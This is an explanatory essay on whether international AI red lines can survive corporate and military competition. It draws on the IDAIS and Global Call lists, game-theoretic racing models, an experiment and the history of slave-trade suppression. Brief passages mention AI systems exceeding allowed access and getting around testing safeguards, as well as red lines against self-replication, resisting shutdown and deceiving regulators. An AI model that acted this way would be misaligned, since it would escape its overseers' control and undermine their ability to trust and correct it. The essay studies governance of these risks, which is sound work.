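# Whether agreed AI red lines can last under commercial and state competition

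## What an AI red line is and what it means for one to last

An AI red line is an agreed prohibition on an act, a use or a system behaviour that no party may undertake or allow, whatever the gain. In a much-cited example, the heads of state of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement, cite this as evidence that rivals can agree on such limits. They want more limits, mostly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

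The companies and states that would have to keep these limits compete with each other. A company that crosses a line its rivals respect may win their customers, and a state that does so may gain a military lead. Long before AI, governments prohibited profitable or militarily useful things. Some of those prohibitions held and others collapsed, and comparing them probably gives the best evidence on whether AI red lines can last. The comparison needs clear definitions, because people in the AI debate use "red line" loosely and seldom define what lasting would mean.

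### The two main lists

The older list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the group met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attending, and presented its proposals to senior Chinese officials on the second day. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of that meeting, lists five red lines, and the signatories called the list non-exhaustive. The meetings have continued, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the fifth dealt mainly with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

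The Global Call followed in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run it, and more than 300 prominent people have signed. The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Just over five weeks before that deadline, the UN secretary-general was still asking states to develop a framework for AI risk "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The organisers left the exact lines to governments and experts. They give examples on their site but say the campaign does not aim to endorse any particular one.

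| Subject | IDAIS: no AI system should … | Global Call for AI Red Lines, examples: nobody should … |
|---|---|---|
| Replication and self-improvement | be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | develop or deploy systems capable of replicating or "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization" |
| Power and control | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | develop systems that people cannot shut down at once if they lose meaningful control |
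| Weapons of mass destruction | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", nor go against the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons | deploy systems that facilitate the development of such weapons or violate those treaties |
| Cyberattacks | be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | release, without control, "cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure" |
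| Deception | be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines | (no direct counterpart) |

The Global Call's examples also cover what people do with AI: giving it nuclear launch authority, using weapons that kill without meaningful human control, social scoring and mass surveillance, passing a machine off as a human, producing child sexual abuse material, and manipulating whole populations with systems more persuasive than human experts.

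The organisers report that the same six subjects came up in every workshop they held: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a London meeting of 76 experts in December 2025, where participants added the control of critical infrastructure and human rights. People who attend meetings on red lines tend to favour having them, so this is weak evidence of what rival governments would sign. Agreement on subjects also doesn't settle the wording, which determines what counts as a breach. For example, a company that builds a powerful hacking agent and keeps it under strict access controls has crossed the IDAIS line on cyberattacks, which covers what a system is able to do, but not the Global Call's line, which covers uncontrolled release.

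### Thresholds, pauses and principles

Many of the limits people call red lines, including a ban on autonomous weapons, are still proposals. UN-backed talks on these weapons in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an extension to 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Parties have agreed to other limits, but those are not full prohibitions.

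Risk thresholds are the hardest to distinguish from red lines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes risk as the likelihood of an event combined with the severity of the harm, and a risk threshold limits that combination. Since likelihoods are very hard to estimate for AI, developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines these as model capabilities, fixed in advance, at which additional safety measures become necessary. A company doesn't break a rule when its model passes such a threshold, and it can sell the model once it has added the required measures.

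Most of what companies have promised has this form. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts 16 developers that signed commitments at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The condition lets a developer proceed if it mitigates the risk adequately. The Global Call's organisers nevertheless regard frontier safety policies (a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, or a halt) as red lines already in operation. They point to OpenAI's rule that it will halt development of a model with critical cyber-offence capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. That seems generous. The rule is a threshold with a demanding duty attached, because the halt ends once the company has written down safeguards it considers sufficient, and a red line allows no such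 exception.

The IDAIS scientists wanted both red lines and separate "early-warning thresholds". Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed these thresholds as capability levels at which a model may be close to crossing a red line, so that scrutiny tightens before any model crosses it.

A temporary pause is designed to end. Some campaigners, for example, want developers to stop training the most powerful models until they know how to make them safe. A developer that resumes training once that condition is met has not violated the pause. A rival that dislikes the pause can wait for it to end, which it could not do with a standing prohibition.

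General principles have the opposite weakness, in that hardly anything violates them. At a summit in Spain in 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed 20 non-binding principles on military AI, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. One of these principles affirms human responsibility over AI-powered weapons. A defence ministry could affirm that in good faith and still field almost any weapon it liked. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight co-authors argue in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* that a prohibited behaviour should be "well-defined and measurable". Otherwise, other parties cannot show that a particular act is a breach.

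### What a red line forbids, and to whom

A prohibition can apply to building something, having it or using it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that where these governments prohibit anything involving general-purpose AI, they mostly prohibit uses, and that about half of the use bans are in binding law. The international debate is largely about capabilities, which use bans do not restrict.

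Development bans reach further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit each party from developing or deploying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It would also ban work that materially advances toward superintelligence, because nobody can tell in advance which step would produce it. The AI lists include almost no bans on possession. The draft treaty comes closest, with a clause that would let only its parties own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

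A party can defect more easily from a use ban than from a development ban. Under a use ban, it is allowed to keep the forbidden technology in working order, so it can break the rule overnight. If development is banned too, a party that decides to cross the line needs months or years of work before it gains anything. The parties also give up more under a development ban from the first day, because they lose the harmless uses along with the dangerous ones.

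Red lines also differ in whose conduct they govern. Some limit what a person, company or army does with AI. Others, called behavioural red lines here, limit how the system itself behaves, whatever its user has asked for. Russell and his co-authors give the example of an AI agent that spies through webcams because this helps it carry out a legitimate request. A system can therefore cross a behavioural red line without anyone having decided that it should. This is no longer hypothetical. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports on an appeal by 22 political leaders, who stated in September 2026 that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

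The threat of punishment works on people who are making a choice, so it suits limits on how AI is used. For limits on how AI behaves, Russell and his co-authors would add design requirements that apply before a system is deployed. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a commentary on the OECD's AI site, goes further and would require developers to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the line, though it concedes that for many current language models they "probably" cannot. If that is right, the human decision that matters is the company's earlier one to train or release a system whose behaviour it cannot vouch for. Competition affects that decision as strongly as it affects any other. That decision is also why the definition of a red line includes the words "or allow", which stop a developer from excusing itself by saying that the machine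 did it.

### What it means for a prohibition to last

A red line that its parties accept is a norm, a shared standard of what actors of a given kind ought to do, whether or not it is law. Some norms become taboos, which are so strong that people normally do not consider the forbidden act an option. A prohibition persists if it stays in force even though some party could gain by crossing it. An act that crosses the line is a breach, and a prohibition can persist despite isolated breaches if other parties treat them as breaches. A prohibition erodes when it weakens as breaches go unanswered, exceptions multiply or the parties loosen the text.

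This definition is hard to apply to a rule that nobody has yet wanted to break. The American-Chinese understanding on nuclear weapons has stood since 2024, but nothing in the public record shows that it has stopped either government from doing something it wanted to do. The Global Call's organisers also cite the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons as a precedent, though they acknowledge that the largest military powers refused to join. The treaty's members may comply for decades, but that would be little evidence of how a nuclear power would behave under a similar ban. Such rules are in force and may be valuable, but they have not been tested.

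From outside, a very successful taboo looks much the same as a prohibition no one had reason to break. If officials never consider the forbidden act, there will be no record that they were tempted. This is why the definition depends on whether a party could gain by crossing the line, not on whether it wanted to. A prohibition had some effect if parties kept to it when they had a real advantage to gain by breaking it, but their compliance is uninformative if they had none. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of what parties stood to gain and lose at the time, and for AI much of that evidence is secret or does not exist yet.

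A breach of a red line need not end it, just as murders do not show that the law against murder has lapsed. The other parties' response is better evidence of whether the line still holds than the breach itself. If they penalise the offender, or if the offender hides the act, denies it or pleads an exception, then those involved still treat the rule as binding. Condemnation that requires no sacrifice from the speaker is weaker evidence, and if nothing more ever follows, the next party considering a breach will notice. No set number of breaches marks the end of a red line. The practical test is whether a party considering a breach still has reason to expect consequences. When an AI system crosses a behavioural line by itself, the developer's response also matters. The developer can report the event, stop the system and change how it trains the next one, or it can treat the event as an ordinary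 software bug.

Erosion is hardest to notice when everyone still professes a rule but the rule forbids less than it once did. A company might promise never to release a model above a certain capability and then raise the level each time a model approaches it. It could keep that promise without ever holding back a model. A rule can also weaken with no change to its text. The Future Society records that participants at the London meeting warned that "meaningful human control" of weapons may come to mean a person who approves whatever the machine recommends. Such cases can be judged by whether the rule still forbids an act that it forbade at the outset. Not every amendment is erosion, since rules about a fast-moving technology need revision and some revisions tighten them. An amendment is suspect when it permits an act that a party was under pressure to commit.

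The only evidence that a rule can last is that parties kept it when they stood to gain from breaking it. The rule's age and the number of signatures prove little on their own.

### Commercial and state competition

Companies are tempted to cross red lines because a developer that holds back may lose buyers to a rival with a more capable product, then the investors who pay for its computing power, and then the researchers who want to work on the most advanced systems. Participants in London expected companies to resist red lines by lobbying and by threatening to withdraw their services from strict jurisdictions. A government can relieve much of the competitive pressure by imposing the same rule on every firm in its market.

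States compete for security and relative power, with no government above them. An adversary may gain what a state loses through restraint, and losing a war is harder to recover from than losing a contract. The same participants attributed the difficulty of military red lines to fear that self-imposed limits bring strategic disadvantage. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" at the summit in Spain. Commercial and state pressures also reinforce each other. The London group thought it likely that both companies and governments would cite national security to get around limits on AI development.

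A prohibition that has lasted under one kind of competition may therefore still fail under the other, so each kind needs its own historical test. The slave trade is a useful test for commercial competition because shipowners, merchants and planters could still make large profits from it after governments had outlawed it. We can use chemical weapons to study state competition, since armies that had gas had to decide during wars whether to forgo a weapon the enemy might use first.

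## Why competitors cross lines they would all rather keep

Two rivals can both want a red line and still both cross it. Game theory explains this with a game between two players, which may be companies or states. Each player either keeps the line or crosses it, and its payoff depends on both choices. A player gets T (temptation) if it crosses alone, R (reward) if both keep the line, P (punishment) if both cross, and S (sucker) if it keeps the line alone.

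| A player's payoff if it … | Rival keeps the line | Rival crosses |
|---|---|---|
| keeps the line | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| crosses | T = 5 | P = 1 |

### Temptation and fear

These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, in which T > R > P > S. If its rival keeps the line, a player gets 5 by crossing and 3 by keeping it. If the rival crosses, the player gets 1 by crossing and 0 by keeping the line. Crossing is better whatever the rival does, so both players cross and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Reassurance doesn't help, because a player certain that its rival will keep the line still does better by crossing.

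In an assurance game, R is larger than T. Suppose that crossing alone brings 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the forbidden system endangers its owner as well. Each player now prefers to keep the line if it is confident enough that the other will. A player who thinks the rival will keep the line with probability q expects 3q from keeping it and 2q + (1 − q) from crossing, so it keeps the line if q is at least one half. If holding back alone were much worse, say S = −3, the player would need to be 80% sure. A player can therefore cross because it fears the rival will, even though neither would gain by crossing a line the other keeps.

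Players in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties that make crossing less attractive, whereas players in an assurance game mainly need good information about each other. The Dutch defence minister described military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, but some AI executives talk as though they were in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These remarks are weak evidence about payoffs, because an executive who intended to race ahead of a paused industry would have good reason to give the same answer.

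### Repetition and slow detection

Rivals usually face the same choice repeatedly, so each can threaten to retaliate if the other crosses the line. Suppose both keep the line until one learns that the other has crossed it, after which both cross it forever. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next period's payoff relative to this one's. It is lower for a player who is impatient or expects the competition to end soon.

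A player who always keeps the line gets R in every period, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1 − δ). If it crosses instead and the rival needs k periods to notice, it gets T for k periods and P in every period after that:

T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k P/(1 − δ)

Keeping the line is at least as good if R ≥ T(1 − δ^k) + δ^k P. Rearranging gives the condition

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a breach gains per period while hidden, and the bottom is how much the breacher's payoff drops once the rival responds. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is one half. If δ is 0.9, δ^6 is 0.53 and δ^7 is 0.48, so the line holds for detection delays of up to six periods and fails at seven. Keeping the line is worth 30 in total, compared with 28.7 for a breach the rival notices after six periods and 30.9 for one it notices after seven.

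The longest safe delay depends on the other numbers. It drops to three periods if δ is 0.8, and to two if δ stays at 0.9 but the temptation T rises from 5 to 9. A line that held for years under slow inspection can therefore fail because crossing it became more profitable, even if no one became less honest.

The threat in this game is credible, because once the rival is crossing, a player who returned to the line alone would get S instead of P. It is also crude, because a single breach or false alarm ends the line for good. A shorter punishment would let the line survive an isolated breach but would deter less.

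All of this assumes that the breacher is still around to suffer the punishment and that the punishment still hurts. A breakout, a secret or sudden move past the line to gain a lead, may win outright. Suppose that by the time the rival notices, the breacher has with probability w gained a lead that nobody can reverse, and so goes on receiving T forever. The condition becomes

δ^k (1 − w) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

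With the same numbers, if the rival notices a breach after one period, the line holds as long as the breach has no more than a 44% chance of outright victory. If noticing takes six periods, a 6% chance is enough to break the line. When victory is certain, the left side is zero and the line fails however patient the competitors are. The rival then has no response window, which is the time between detecting a breakout and the point when a response would be too late. It may still be willing to retaliate, but retaliation can no longer hurt the breacher.

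### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started the formal study of this problem for AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, the prospect of finishing first leads developers to sacrifice more safety for speed. Each developer decides only once how much to sacrifice, so none can watch a rival and respond.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can observe and respond to each other. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. While the leader is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of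 a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on how far the leader is past the threshold, and it never falls as that distance grows.

Racing means developing at full speed, while pacing means developing no faster than safety improves. This limit moves, so it isn't a red line in the strict sense, but a firm deciding whether to exceed it faces the same temptation as it would with a red line.

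Each firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. But an endless race also brings a rising hazard. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value. Two cutoffs divide the possible values of the effective hazard into three regions. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The example uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½.

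| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β) | below 0.5 | only racing |
| between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | both racing and pacing |
| above (1 − g)α | above 1 | only pacing |

When the hazard is low, the firms gain more from the extra growth than they lose from the danger. They prefer racing together to pacing together, so P exceeds R and they have no line they would rather keep. The model counts only the firms' own lost profits. The firms could therefore find it worth risking a disaster that killed many people, even if the gamble was terrible for the public, and better monitoring between the firms would not change that.

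Between the cutoffs the firms are in something close to an assurance game. Both do better by pacing, and the threat of a permanent race is enough to keep them pacing. But if each expects the other to race, both race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead. If the leader slows down and its rival then paces alongside it, both are permanently safe. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader per unit of its initial profit, while racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the leader races even though it gains only about 1.5% by doing so.

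The upper cutoff depends only on α because a leader who slows down against a rival determined to keep racing gives up its own growth without slowing the rival's. Without a promise from anyone, the leader benefits from slowing down, at least for a while, only when the hazard outweighs that whole loss.

In this model, pacing is easier to sustain when the technology is more dangerous, firms are more patient, or safety research is faster. It is harder to sustain when it starts late. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing even when its rival would have cooperated, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave the leader exposed to the hazard in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know how large the hazard is, but real developers disagree about this. A developer that thinks the danger is small will believe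 that only racing makes sense, even if its rivals promise to slow down.

### Hidden capabilities and late news

The model so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, but AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag before a new capability becomes visible and starts to earn profits and create risk. A firm can then accelerate unseen for the length of the lag. Its rival starts racing once it finds out, but by then the firm that cheated has a lead it can keep.

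In the region where only racing was possible, no lag is short enough to make pacing work. With a high effective hazard, pacing works at any lag. In between, it works only up to a maximum lag, much as the line in the repeated game held with six periods of delay but not seven. That maximum depends heavily on the hazard. With the values from the table, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, the paper's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, a third lower, the maximum is about 0.09, so the firms have to see each other's work about seven times sooner.

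*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, came out two months earlier and examines a simpler race in which firms can learn late that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops can never restart, and the danger comes only from advancing the technology, not from having it. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point in every equilibrium. At that point a firm would not want to go further even if its rival had stopped, so whichever firm stops first can count on the other to stop too.

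If the news arrives after a random delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. When the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, as well as others in which both stop. When the delay is short enough, the firms stop in every equilibrium. They may still stop too late, because each wants the other to stop first, but the upper bound on the expected overshoot falls roughly in proportion as the delay gets shorter.

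How long a delay in news is too long depends on the numbers assumed. In one example, racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, and endless racing is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units on average. Slow monitoring is good enough in that case because racing is so dangerous.

Distrust does more damage than delay in this model. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might face a rival that will never stop. If a firm thinks this likely enough, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even between two firms that would both have been willing to stop. Better monitoring can make matters worse before it makes them better. It gives a firm more reason to stop first, since its rival will find out sooner, but a firm also loses less by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. In their example, with about an 8% chance that the rival is rational, an agreement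 to stop at the same moment collapses once the average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped falls below roughly 2.3 units of time. Stopping first does not become worthwhile until the delay is below about 0.56.

This result implies that a little transparency is not always better than none, but it depends on the assumption that a firm that stops cannot restart. A company that has promised not to cross a red line can cross it next month, so the later model, in which firms can speed up or slow down at any time, is the better guide to most red lines.

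### An experiment on falling behind

There is little direct evidence on whether people behave like the players in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed data from 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology against one competitor. In each round, each participant chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split it.

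Players also earned more in each round by choosing Unsafe. Against a Safe rival they earned 2.4, compared with 1 for choosing Safe, and against an Unsafe rival they earned 2, compared with 0.6. But anyone who won or tied risked losing everything they had earned in the task. That risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

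Two Unsafe players earn twice as much per round as two Safe ones, so a single round of the experiment is not a prisoner's dilemma. Over a whole game, however, the final risk can reverse that advantage. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe end up with 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect roughly 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, but only about 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

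Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices in the race. The group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The regression results suggest that this group took more risks, as one would expect, although a figure caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

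The findings about competition come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest finding is that people copied their rivals. In the simplest version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. In the most detailed versions, they were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high for someone who had just played Safe. The threat in a repeated game relies on this kind of retaliation, but it also means that one unsafe move can set off others.

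The evidence for the paper's title is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the same estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The most detailed model also explains very little of the variation in players' choices.

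This is not strong evidence about companies, but it supports copying more than it supports panic among laggards. The participants, 44% of them from South Africa, decided alone, while companies have boards, regulators and reputations to consider. The risk in the game fell only on the person who took it, whereas an AI disaster would also hit rivals and the public. Every participant faced a competitor under the same rules, so the experiment could not test whether competition makes people act less safely. Comparing groups with and without a rival, or with and without an enforceable agreement, would be more informative.

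### One lab's restraint and a common rule

If rivals copy each other, one company might hope that by holding back first it will lead others to do the same. Such unilateral restraint differs from a common rule, which binds all relevant competitors at once. In the two-player game, if only one player stops crossing the line, its payoff falls from P to S and its rival's rises from P to T. If both obey a common rule, both payoffs rise from P to R.

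*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the difference. In its model, three AI companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power for research on more capable models. They start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and work toward AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A company that gets there sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. But a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain, and slower progress leaves more time for safety research.

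| | Share of computing power for capability research | Time to the end point | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company cuts to 0.06%, rivals respond | 35% (each rival) | about 20 months (rivals) | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A company that almost entirely gives up capability research on its own gets 27% of the risk reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound everyone. Its rivals cut their capability research too, from 50% to 35%, but by Gan's formula this delays them by only about two months. A company that cuts its capability research to 10% gets a slightly larger fraction, 30%, of the benefit of a common limit at that level. With a smaller prize, Gan finds that rivals would respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

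Two forces drive the race in the model. Each of the three companies counts only its own third of the danger that its research creates, and each gains by getting ahead of the others in the contest for the prize. Together, these forces make a racing company 33 times as reluctant as the group to accept another month's delay. Without the contest, the companies would put 0.33% of their computing power into capability research. If they still competed but each counted all the danger from its own research, they would put in 3.1%. With both forces, they put in 50%. Two companies would put in 11%, and four or five would put in 95%, the highest share that the model allows.

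The contrast between 18 and 69 months depends heavily on assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgements. Gan also assumed that racing companies devote half of their computing power to capability research, and set the strength of competition so that they would choose to do so. The size of the prize, the growth of computing power and the split between two sources of danger are assumptions too. The benefit of delay comes from another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. The model does produce the 69 months, but that figure describes a near halt in capability research, which few people would call a speed limit.

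If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still helps, but it lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model cannot reproduce its own starting point, in which companies settle on a 50% share, at any strength of contest if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12%. Companies would still race in both cases. With a shorter period and the original strength of contest, they race harder. Below 12% risk, their impatience and their neglect of the danger to others push them past 50% even with no prize at stake. Still, Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed race, where the risk should be higher, but a reader who accepts such figures has little reason to rely on the table.

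That unilateral restraint does little is more certain than the exact percentages, because it follows from the structure of the contest. A company that holds back removes only its own part of the danger, and its rivals still compete for the prize. Gan similarly concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

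A shared pledge to slow down would not hold by itself either. If all the companies complied, they would stay level, and any of them could improve its odds of winning by secretly speeding up. Gan leaves detecting such cheating to a separate model of agreements between countries. A common rule remains better than unilateral restraint only if the other parties can discover a secret advance and respond before the cheater benefits.

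## How the slave trade was suppressed against its profits

Britain gave up the Atlantic slave trade in 1807 and spent the next sixty years trying to make its rivals do the same. Its campaign was a long test of whether one competitor's restraint can become a common rule. The trade was legal and profitable at the time. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, reports that British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805. British colonies, which relied on slave labour, produced 55% of the world's sugar, and both shares were rising.

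### A ban that others did not enforce

The 1807 Act barred British subjects from the trade, closed British ports to foreign slavers and stopped slave imports into the British West Indies. It did not free people who were already enslaved. Some British merchants carried on under foreign flags, and Parliament raised the penalties. From 1811 anyone who imported slaves risked fourteen years in a penal colony, and from 1824 the law treated slave trading as piracy.

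British abolitionists expected other countries to follow quickly. Denmark had already decided to leave the trade, partly because its officials thought Britain and France would soon abolish it and then press smaller nations to do the same. A federal ban took effect in the United States in 1808. But Martinez points out in *Slave Trade on Trial* that no country could end an international business alone, because slave merchants could get around bans that covered only some countries' ships.

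At the end of the Napoleonic Wars, abolitionists collected 750,000 signatures to make the British government seek a general ban on the slave trade in the peace negotiations. In February 1815, at the Congress of Vienna, eight European powers declared the trade contrary to humanity and morality. They set no date for ending it and created no means of enforcement, so a government could endorse the declaration while its merchants continued to trade slaves.

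Britain then negotiated with one government at a time. By 1826 the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil had agreed in principle to end the trade, but Britain found these promises nearly useless without a mutual right of search, which allowed each country's warships to stop and search merchant ships flying the other's flag. Without that right, the Royal Navy had no legal power over foreign slave ships in peacetime.

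Britain also wanted mixed courts, in which officials from both countries would decide whether a captured ship was a slaver. It wanted these courts to be able to condemn a ship that was obviously equipped to carry slaves, even if the navy had found none on board. Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues found in *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century* that only one in three intercepted slave vessels had captives on board. A court that could condemn only ships carrying captives would have had to release many that were on their way to pick them up.

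Other governments resisted searches as an infringement of their sovereignty, and many French and American observers suspected that Britain wanted control of the seas. History Reclaimed, a group that contests harsh accounts of Britain's past, traces this resistance to the damage that British naval blockades had done to both countries in wartime. France agreed to mutual search in 1831, but British seizures of French ships caused so much anger that the two governments suspended the agreement in 1845. The United States did not agree to mutual search until 1862. Slavers who could no longer use one country's flag switched to another, often the American one.

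### What the patrols achieved

The trade hardly shrank for decades. Eltis (2007) estimates in *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* that slavers shipped 12.5 million people from Africa over the whole history of the trade. According to the BBC, about a quarter of them crossed after 1807, which would be about 3.1 million people. Slave ships carried more than 80,000 people a year from Africa in the 1820s, and well over a million more in the next two decades.

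SlaveVoyages' *Dobo* (2008) reports that in the sixty years after 1807, naval cruisers captured 1,985 slave ships and freed 177,000 people. Royal Museums Greenwich credits the West Africa Squadron, the Royal Navy's main anti-slavery force, with 1,600 of the ships and 150,000 of the people. The squadron usually had fewer than ten ships before 1835 and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s.

These captures were a small part of the trade. Domingues da Silva and colleagues calculate that all the navies together detained less than a quarter of slaving voyages and diverted about 6% of the captives. These figures include voyages to Cuba and Brazil made while that trade was still lawful. Excluding them would roughly double the share of captives whom the navies freed, but nearly nine in ten would still have reached the Americas or died on the way.

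The slave trade remained profitable even when merchants lost an occasional ship. Eltis notes that slave prices were rising to record levels when the trade ended, so a merchant who lost one cargo could make up for it on the next. Enforcement probably contributed to the high prices by making captives scarcer and voyages riskier, and so increased the reward for slavers who got past the patrols.

The mixed courts were partly successful. Treaties between Britain and five other countries created them in eight places, from Freetown in Sierra Leone to New York. They freed close to half of all the captives whom navies and other authorities rescued. The courts in Freetown freed most of these, and those in four of the eight places never freed anyone. National admiralty courts freed most of the remaining captives.

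SlaveVoyages reports that most of the people described as freed became self-sufficient farmers or fishermen, but about a quarter went to the British West Indies as contract labourers, and a few thousand lived as slaves in all but name. Many others died on the captured ships before reaching a court.

### How Brazil and Cuba stopped

By the middle of the nineteenth century, nearly 80% of Atlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarises research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. Britain first tried to negotiate, but when Portugal would not accept an effective treaty, Parliament authorised the navy in 1839 to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's permission. Portugal gave in three years later.

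Brazil had promised in 1826 to end the trade. In 1845, according to Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, it declared that the treaty had lapsed and closed the mixed court in Rio de Janeiro. The British Parliament responded with the Aberdeen Act, which allowed the navy to seize Brazilian slavers anyway. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian waters and harbours, burned slave ships and the depots on shore, and pursued slavers inland. Kaufmann and Pape call this a short undeclared war. Brazil passed a new law against the trade that September. Once its authorities began to arrest slavers at the end of the year, the traffic fell to its lowest level in two centuries.

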